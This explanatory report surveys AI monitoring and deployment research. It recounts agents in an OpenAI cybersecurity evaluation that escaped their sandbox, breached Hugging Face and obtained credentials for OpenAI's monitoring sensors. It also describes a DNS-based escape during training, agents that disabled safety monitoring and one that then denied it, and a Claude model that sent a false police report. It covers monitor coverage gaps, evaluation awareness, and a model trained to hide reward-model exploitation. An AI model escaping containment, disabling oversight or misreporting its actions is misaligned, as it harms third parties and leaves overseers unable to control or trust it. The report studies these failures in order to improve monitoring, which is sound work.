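- On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using the board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
- In early July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that this prompted a security investigation, though OpenAI still didn't understand the scale of the activity.
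- On 8 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service, the agents set up a new board.

OpenAI's staff and security tool were therefore the first to notice the activity that led to the attack. The Indian Express writes that the agents broke into systems for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. In Sabin's account, which is less flattering to OpenAI, people saw parts of the activity and chose not to stop it. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that someone reported the attack to the authorities before either company understood what was happening.

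The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July they exploited a known vulnerability and eventually gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its cybersecurity monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool, so a developer needs to keep its monitors well separated from the agents they watch.

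OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This may help explain the decision in June. The on-call staff had evidence of odd network activity from a security tool, but no misalignment monitor was checking the agents' reasoning for what they were trying to do. OpenAI has since admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

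### Replaying the incident

OpenAI later ran the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff enough time to intervene.

The replay shows that the new system can recognise this particular attack, which is a reasonable minimum to expect. It is much weaker evidence that the system would catch the next one. OpenAI expanded the system because of this incident and already knew what the agents had done, so the test was far easier than detecting something new. Even in a fair test, one success would be weak evidence, because a monitor that catches only 5% of such incidents would still pass one time in 20.

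Recorded agents also can't react. If staff had shut down the message board, live agents might have found another way to communicate, as they did in July. They might also have written less in their chains of thought if they had learned that a monitor was reading them, as Astra did in one of OpenAI's tests.

Most importantly, the replay tests the alert but not the human decision. In June, staff received an alert and let the evaluation continue. A similar failure could happen under the current paging system, because alerts from evaluations reach people only during working hours. An alert on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, about twice the margin OpenAI reports. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay, and OpenAI doesn't say how many false alarms its staff would have had to handle at the same time.

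### The escape in September

A live incident in September provides better evidence. During a training run, a model used a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that staff could investigate while the run was still under way.

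OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, to improve its security, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

This time the staff didn't know in advance what would happen, and an alert led to a decision. But the escape happened during frontier reinforcement learning, the only work for which OpenAI pages people at any hour. The same alert from an evaluation might have waited until morning, and an alert from a Codex session would not have paged anyone.

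The monitors also detected the escape only after it had happened. Eighteen minutes is fast enough for an attack that takes many hours, like the one on Hugging Face, but too slow for an agent that deletes a database with one command. The September case can't show how often the system works, because any escape the monitors missed may still be unknown.

### Agents that weakened their monitoring

Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports two cases from October 2026 in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring during coding work. In the first, on 3 October, GPT-6.1 Sol treated a researcher's instruction not to post anything on Slack as a reason to stop safety alerts as well. In the second, on 6 October, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while moving a program and then told the user that it hadn't.

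Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave neither case its highest priority rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately. The company also didn't stop either run automatically. In the first case, the monitor kept recording problems, but its alerts reached nobody.

The ratings suggest a weakness in how OpenAI ranks alerts. Turning off a monitor can look less urgent than deleting data or breaking into a server because it causes no direct harm. But it removes protection against later harm, and more activity goes unmonitored the longer the response takes, so it arguably deserves a fast response even if the agent has done nothing else wrong.

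OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent started a new deployment with monitoring turned off. The system still monitored the original agent, but not the work it had launched. Coverage is hard to maintain when agents can create other agents, because each new one needs its own monitoring.

The company has responded by changing Auto-Review, a reviewer it requires for all internal Codex use, to look specifically for attempts to disable misalignment monitoring and block them. It also plans to require a monitoring safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work. The system would automatically end any work that didn't meet this requirement. This is better protection than telling agents to leave the monitors on, because it wouldn't rely on agents to pass that instruction along.

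OpenAI doesn't yet know why the agents acted this way. The agents may not have understood why the monitoring mattered, or the models may have a general tendency to avoid it. To find out, the company plans to compare matched test cases, restart agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine their activations. The cause matters because clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding, but a model that tends to avoid monitoring could look for another way to avoid it.

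### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

Google DeepMind proposes judging monitoring by its coverage, its ability to detect problems, and its response time. Multiplied together, these determine the share of incidents that a company can stop:

share stopped = coverage × recall × share of detected cases handled in time

A very accurate monitor can't make up for poor coverage or slow staff. If a company monitors 90% of its traffic, catches 90% of the incidents in that traffic (the monitor's recall), and handles half of those in time, it stops only about 40% of all incidents.

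Anthropic's system, which Diario TI describes from the company's August 2026 risk report, is weak in both coverage and speed. AI monitors review transcripts of Anthropic staff's work with Claude only afterwards, too late to stop an agent immediately. The monitors are weaker models than the ones they watch, whereas OpenAI found that a monitor built on Sol worked best. Another monitor looks for reward hacking in training data.

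The company says most of its high-risk internal use takes place in systems it monitors, but it gives no percentage. For some other traffic, it reviews only a random 0.2%. That traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models accessed real systems without permission.

At that rate, about 350 similar incidents would have to occur for Anthropic to have an even chance of sampling at least one, assuming it samples sessions independently. With OpenAI's 5% sample, the figure is 14. The samples also serve different purposes, because OpenAI takes its 5% from traffic that its probes have already screened.

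Human review at Anthropic can take days, and one incident went undiscovered for 72 days. A Claude model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This reduces the need for fast monitoring there, since an agent without internet access can't easily affect outsiders, though OpenAI's experience shows that such barriers can fail.

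Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 that treats AI agents as possible insider threats, like disloyal employees. The plan adapts MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' techniques, to describe what agents might do. A prototype has reviewed about a million coding tasks after the fact, and DeepMind based a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent on that prototype.

Most of the events the prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or overeagerness to finish a task, similar to what OpenAI found in its coding agents. DeepMind's head of security has said parts of the plan are already in use, but the company hasn't said which.

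| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When review happens | During the work, often within minutes | After the work | After the work in the prototype, live for Gemini Spark |
| Disclosed coverage | All internal tool use of frontier models | Most high-risk use, and 0.2% of some other traffic | About a million coding tasks |
| Human response | Usually within 15 minutes where paging is on | Can take days | Not disclosed |

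OpenAI describes the fastest response, but its figures apply only where paging is on. DeepMind has said too little for a fair comparison. Outside reviewers have found gaps in coverage at OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of its gaps.

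## What can real traffic teach researchers about how models behave?

Most of the sessions a monitor reads contain no incident, but together they show what people use models for and how the models usually respond. Researchers have language models label, group and count the conversations, because no team could read millions of them and many users would object to people reading theirs. Researchers can also replay old conversations with a new model to forecast how it will behave after release.

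### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic introduced Clio, its tool for studying how people use Claude, in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns raw conversations into descriptions of common patterns:

1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information. These answers, along with simple facts such as the number of turns, are the conversation's facets.
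2. An embedding model converts one of the written facets into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the lists into clusters. It places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats until the clusters settle.
4. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
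5. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
6. A model checks the summaries, and Clio removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.
7. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad topics to narrow ones, for analysts to browse.

The minimum cluster sizes make it unlikely that a cluster describes one person. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. The final check scores each summary from 1, for direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for general details only. Tamkin and colleagues also treat information as private if it could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 employees.

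Researchers ran Clio on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. But Clio's summaries are free text, so it's difficult to give a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect the output. The protection depends on four imperfect filters, two of which rely on a model following an instruction to omit private details.

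To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations may be harder to sort, because people change the subject and don't write to fit a category. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer can afford to do it often.

Clio can reveal misuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were generating spam for search engines. The company also used Clio to find topics where its safety classifiers flagged too much or too little, and to watch for unexpected uses after launching new capabilities. Since then, Anthropic's researchers have used Clio to study the values Claude expresses and the ways it might mislead people.

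The minimum cluster size limits what Clio can find. With a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster and a sample of one million, a pattern must appear in at least one conversation in 20,000 to form its own cluster. Clio either discards rarer patterns or merges them into larger clusters, where an analyst may not notice them. Tamkin and colleagues' published results also leave out Claude's business customers and API users, so they give little information about agents working for companies.

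### The values Claude expresses

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Clio's methods to study the values in Claude's answers. They treated any judgement about what is good or important as a value if it seemed to guide an answer. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the answer expresses the value "personal agency".

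The researchers took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model removed those that were mainly factual, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in each remaining conversation, 3,307 different values in all. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Three-quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time.

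Many values were closely tied to particular tasks. To measure this, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value appeared in a task with how often it would appear if the two were unrelated:

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂))

O is the observed count, E is the expected count, p₁ is the value's share of the table, and p₂ is the task's share. Suppose a table contains 10,000 value labels, of which 2% are "healthy boundaries" and 5% come from relationship advice. If the value and the task were unrelated, about 10 labels would fall into both groups. If 60 do, r is 50 / √(10 × 0.98 × 0.95), or about 16. Chance alone rarely produces a figure above 3.

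In the real data, "historical accuracy" had an r of 24.55 in discussions of controversial historical events. However, r increases with sample size. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would raise the 16 in the example to 52, so a link with a high r is unlikely to be due to chance but may still be weak.

Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of the conversations, mostly when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. Some rare and undesirable values on the list came from conversations in which users may have got around Claude's training, and the researchers passed these on to Anthropic's safety teams.

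Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8% of the time, but agreeing is easy when a label such as "helpfulness" fits almost any useful answer. Reviewers who had to list the values themselves might have chosen different ones. A Claude model did the labelling, so it may have described other Claude models in the terms Anthropic trained it to use.

The study can't fairly compare Claude's values with its users' values. The labelling model inferred Claude's values from what Claude did, but to protect privacy it recorded users' values only if they stated them. This largely explains why it found no human values in 54.9% of conversations but no AI values in only 1.4%.

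### Conversations that could mislead users

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio in *Who's in Charge?* to look for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make judgments that go against their own values, or act against those values. They call these three kinds of disempowerment potential.

| Kind | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
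| Value judgement distortion | A user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude |
| Action distortion | A user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life |

They measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or does later. The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind.

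Severe reality distortion was the most common severe problem, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of problem, compared with less than 1% for software development. An overall average would hide this difference, because software development makes up about 40% of the traffic.

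The researchers then examined 132 clusters, drawn from 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion. The distortion came most often from Claude enthusiastically agreeing with what the user already believed, and less often from invented facts. In some conversations Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were watching the user.

Some users acted on what Claude told them. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. In another 0.018%, they showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some people regretted sending messages Claude had written because the messages didn't sound like them. These rates are probably too low, since few people return to the same conversation to report how things turned out.

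The severe rates depend heavily on the labelling model. Opus came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rate. The filter also lost just over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, which would make the measured rates too low.

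Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using conversations on which people had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any model. New Claude models came out around then, but different people may also have been leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

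In the same data, users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They may be getting what they want in the moment, even if it harms them later. Training a model on user approval could therefore encourage this behaviour, and a developer that looks only for unhappy users would miss much of it.

### Failures that users' reactions reveal

OpenAI looks for unhappy users because their reactions can point to failures that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how a reasoning model reads past ChatGPT conversations and finds those in which the user's mood gets worse. The model then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change, and quotes the evidence. Models then group the diagnoses by theme.

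In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without making a backup or asking for confirmation. The user ran it and reported losing all their data. A reviewer who saw only the request and the code could easily have missed the problem. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times. It couldn't work in the background, and the user waited for hours.

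Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Searching only these conversations finds violations more efficiently but misses most of them. For example, if the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they account for only about 10% of conversations with violations.

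Sheahan tested the judges on real conversations and on deliberately difficult ones written by people, with experts rating the severity of each problem. As a judge, GPT-5 detected problems more accurately than the older models o3 and o1, and its severity ratings were closer to the experts'. The method also reproduced known differences between models, such as GPT-5 having a less casual tone and making fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o. These checks are sensible, but they can't show how many unknown failures the judges miss.

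A judge can also blame the model unfairly. Users get upset for reasons outside the conversation, and knowledge that a user is upset may bias the judge toward finding a mistake. The sample includes only people whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

### Forecasting a new model's behaviour

Williams and colleagues tested deployment simulation, a replay method in which an unreleased model continues de-identified conversations that users had with an older model. A grader model checks the new replies for known types of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast rate for the released model. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real replies and compare the two rates.

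Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026 to study 20 types of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the forecasting method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, that would be a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were around ten times bigger.

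A factor of 1.5 is useful only if simpler methods do worse. One simpler method is to assume that a new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate than this method in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, so the researchers' main hypothesis failed. Simulation was more accurate than forecasts based on OpenAI's difficult test prompts, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

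Simulation did better where behaviour changed most. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, it forecast eight more accurately than the previous model's rate did. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but the researchers could identify the 11 categories only after release. A developer who sees a forecast of a large increase can't yet tell whether it is accurate or an error in the simulation.

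To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, so any difference from its live behaviour had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

User requests may change more with a future model than they did in this study. A new product, a world event or the start of the school year can change what people ask, and users may try harder tasks on a more capable model. The data also left out business customers, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and people who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data.

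Comparing forecast rates with those measured after release doesn't test the grader's accuracy. If the grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the two rates can match perfectly while both are half the true rate. For misaligned actions, the grader also reads the chain of thought, so forecasts could become less reliable if models reveal less there.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. To look for rarer failures, the company uses auditor agents, which keep changing a task to try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI reports that models in these audits used other people's credentials and invented replacement records without telling the user.

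Outside researchers can use a less accurate version of the method by replaying public conversations. Williams and colleagues did this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

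### Simulating an agent's tools

If a new model runs a command that the old one didn't, the old transcript has no result for it. To avoid running the command on a live system, the researchers had another language model write the result.

They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's staff. The simulating model could use several sources to make its results realistic:

- the original session, including failures such as a lost connection
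- a copy of the code from that time, in which it could actually run some commands
- a database of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

A separate model then saw a real session and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the extra sources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about the same as guessing. But the simulator and the detector both used GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might still be able to tell the sessions apart.

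OpenAI has since used such simulations in its safety reports. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in one simulation, based on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did something in about one task in 400 that a reasonable user would probably strongly object to. In OpenAI's later comparison with GPT-6 Astra, the monitor flagged Sol at this severity or higher in about one task in 740. The tasks or the monitor may have changed between the two simulations, so neither rate is a fixed property of the model.

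### Whether models notice the simulation

Replayed conversations look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways, including how often the model engaged in metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task itself. OpenAI found that metagaming increased during the training of o3 and later models.

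| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detector calls the session a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 1.20% |
| The model engages in metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

Some real conversations look like tests because users try out the model's abilities or ask for help with schoolwork. The simulated conversations came from GPT-5.2's own past chats, which is an easy case for simulation. A model working as an agent has more chances to notice that a task is artificial, and OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool results can reveal this. Newer models notice these inconsistencies more easily, so they may recognize simulations that earlier models did not.

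### Respecting warnings in tests and in real work

In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, models that often metagamed respected warnings more in production than in similar tests. People often worry about the reverse, that a model will behave well in tests and worse in real use.

The test gave agents long tasks in which they met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. The researchers compared the results with similar moments in de-identified Codex sessions. According to Infobae, in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. They did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

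Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the gap arose because models misjudged the purpose of the test. They found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. For example, an agent that thinks it is being tested on resisting malicious instructions may treat a genuine warning as part of an attack and ignore it.

This could also explain why another study found that agents look safer when they know they are being evaluated. *WARP* examined tests of whether browser agents resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages. On one benchmark, telling the agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points. Agents are right to suspect an attack in that setting, so the same suspicion that would make them fail the test on warnings would help them pass this one.

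*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it reasoned that the request was a test of ability than when it reasoned that it was a test of safety. Training or steering a model to stop mentioning tests may therefore fail to address the assumption that changes its behaviour, which is about what the test measures.

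The real cases also have weaknesses as evidence. Some of the gap may exist because real warnings are easier to understand or obey. The monitors can miss violations in production. OpenAI's internal sessions reflect its researchers' habits, so results from them may not apply to other users.

Safeguards also hide some behaviour. If a safeguard blocks an agent's command, the record shows what the agent tried but not what it would have done next. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what it can learn from real use. Researchers could let the agent continue in a simulation without risking harm to a live system, but this would be informative only if the agent behaved as it would in real work.

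## What does watching a model's internals add to interpretability research?

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computation inside it. Transcripts often fit more than one explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. It may have meant to hide the conflict, or it may have worked out the answer earlier and kept to it. The transcript fits both explanations, so the researchers looked at the activations.

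### What real traffic could add

Researchers usually work out what a feature inside a model represents by reading texts that activate it strongly, then label it. A label based on web articles may not fit what people type into a chatbot. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a warning from Bills and colleagues that a label that performs well may fail when the data change. Researchers could check their labels against real traffic from deployed models.

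Studying rare internal states requires large samples. If a state occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a researcher who wants 200 examples needs about 20 million conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, would contain about ten examples.

Real sessions can also be much longer than test prompts, and a model's behaviour may change gradually over many turns. Users get no sign of such a change if the tone of the answers stays the same, as Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) point out in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*.

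### Sparse autoencoders

Models seem to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in a layer's activation list. Each number therefore contributes to many unrelated concepts and is hard to interpret alone. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the whole list, h, as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction for one feature, and each z is that feature's strength. Training optimizes the autoencoder to reconstruct h accurately while keeping almost every z at zero. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they have to label the features afterwards. The autoencoder that Goodfire built for Rakuten has 32,768 features, eight times the number of values in the layer it reads.

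In deployment, a developer would save each token's active features and their strengths. The main cost is GPU memory rather than storage.

In the rigged-tool case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature affected a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Claude read the question, before it called the tool. When Claude wrote its final answer, it drew on both this early result and the tool's, but more on the early one. Another instrument, described below, picked up references to deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers therefore think Claude registered the conflict at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

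This explains one artificial session. It doesn't show how often the same thing happens to real users, but a developer who had saved features from real traffic could search them for similar cases.

### Do sparse autoencoders beat simple probes?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in user prompts that differ from the training examples. The test was realistic because live traffic nearly always differs from training data. The sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also need much less compute. Because of this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

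In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked at other tasks where sparse autoencoders had seemed promising, such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. Simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they had wanted sparse autoencoders to perform better, but the improvements kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong method for comparison.

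A likely reason is that a sparse autoencoder discards whatever its dictionary doesn't represent. If the dictionary misses harmful intent or represents it poorly, a probe on sparse features receives less information about it than a linear probe, which can use any direction in the activations.

Discarding information may help when the training data are poor, because it leaves a probe fewer accidental patterns to learn. In the Rakuten project, probes on sparse features outperformed ordinary probes on real messages, and also when Goodfire deliberately mislabelled some training examples. Goodfire suggests that its fairly small dictionary may have helped, since larger ones tend to split a concept into several narrow features that transfer less well. It also cites a code-generation study by Karvonen and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders outperformed ordinary probes when data were scarce.

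These results can all be right because the tasks differed. The Google DeepMind team classified the intent of prompts, while Rakuten needed to classify individual tokens in two languages. For a developer who already knows what to detect, a linear probe is the sensible first choice, and a sparse autoencoder is worth the extra resources only if it performs better on that developer's own data.

*Position* (2025) defends sparse autoencoders by arguing that the negative results come from tasks in which researchers already know the concept and want to act on it. It argues that sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding unknown concepts, such as an unrecognized factor that biases a model's answers. This would be an advantage over probes for studying traffic.

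The audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggests a limit to such discovery. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on invented documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The earlier researchers had then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits, which included adding chocolate to recipes. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text didn't help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented bias in reward models.

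In an earlier study of the same model, Bricken and colleagues found that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. Sparse autoencoders may therefore capture mainly what is common in their training text, which is a reason to train them partly on real traffic if this can be done while protecting users' privacy.

### Directions for character traits

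A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery or hostility. Chen and colleagues introduced the method for finding these vectors in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method can start from only a plain-language description of the trait.

Karny and colleagues used a version of the method on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of six traits, a language model wrote five pairs of opposite instructions, such as to be empathetic or unempathetic, and 40 questions that would bring out the difference. Llama answered every question under every instruction, which gave 400 answers per trait. After a second model had removed the answers that didn't show the intended trait, the researchers averaged the activations in each group and subtracted:

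v = average with the trait − average with its opposite

To score a new activation a, they measured how far it extends in the direction of v:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

For example, if v is (2, 0) and a is (1, 3), then a · v = 2 and ‖v‖² = 4, so s is 0.5. The activation goes half as far in the trait's direction as v does.

Scoring a trait this way takes about as little compute as running a linear probe, and a developer can track many traits at once. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses 53 traits to audit open-weight models. Recording all 53 scores for one answer would take 212 bytes, at four bytes each.

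Karny and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 246 people, who predicted how a chatbot would behave and then judged its behaviour after talking to it. Some participants saw no scores, some saw a fixed display, and some saw a display that changed after every message. Both displays improved people's judgements by about 0.36 standard deviations, which is a fairly small effect. The changing display did better than the fixed one by about 0.32. The participants had come for a study, so these sessions may not resemble ordinary use.

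The scores also passed an easy test of accuracy. The researchers instructed the model to show each trait at levels from 1 to 10, and the requested levels explained at least 90% of the variation in the scores. But the scores come from the last token of the user's message, before the model has written anything, so they could partly reflect the requested trait whether or not the model went on to show it. The scores may be less accurate for natural drift, which happens without such instructions.

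Building a persona vector also requires getting the model to display the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) marks some training checkpoints as unusable for building a vector because the model's answers were incoherent or didn't express the persona. The name of a single trait may cover several internal patterns. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), examples of sycophancy fell into two clusters, and probes trained on one cluster did poorly on the other.

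### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant, instead of choosing a trait in advance. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard. Each model answered 240 questions under five instructions for each character. The assistant axis is the model's average activation when behaving normally minus its average activation across the characters. It runs from activations that resemble characters such as the ghost to activations that resemble the normal assistant.

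To study drift, the researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. For each pair of models, they ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models studied stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with coding and writing, but moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened whichever model played the user.

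"Drift" may be a misleading name for some of this movement. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. A low score late in a session may therefore mostly reflect what the user has just written. But the user's messages depend on the earlier conversation, so a session can still go wrong gradually.

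Lu and colleagues also tested whether the position predicts harm. They began 2,750 conversations with different characters and questions, then followed each one with 440 harmful requests. Models further from the assistant end in the first turn complied more often in the second, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for about 15–27% of the variation (the correlations squared). Some of the rest depends on the character. A model playing a demon complies more often than one playing an angel, although both are about equally far from the assistant.

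The axis would probably give many false alarms as an incident monitor, since a harmless request, such as one for a ghost story, also moves the model away from its usual role. It is more promising as a research measurement, because one number per answer is small enough to record for every session. Researchers could then see which kinds of real conversation move a model away from that role. Lu and colleagues propose using the axis as a live signal of drift, but they haven't tested this. The models they studied are smaller than the leading ones, and none of them wrote out reasoning.

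One measurement did use real conversations. Across 18,777 answers from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the main differences between characters accounted for 19–34% of the variation in activations. Most of the rest probably comes from the content and grammar of the answers.

### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser reads one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor predicts the activation from these paragraphs alone.

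Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. They then rewarded the verbaliser when its descriptions led to accurate reconstructions, and trained the reconstructor on the same descriptions. They measured accuracy with

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

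A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers used the method to look for evaluation awareness that didn't appear in Claude Opus 4.6's answers. They compared sessions from 16 tests with staff sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and with sessions from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data. They took 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each session and had the verbaliser describe the activations. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, they classified the session as showing evaluation awareness.

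| Sessions | Share that counted as aware |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test | 26% |
| Staff use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real use of Claude.ai | Under 1% |

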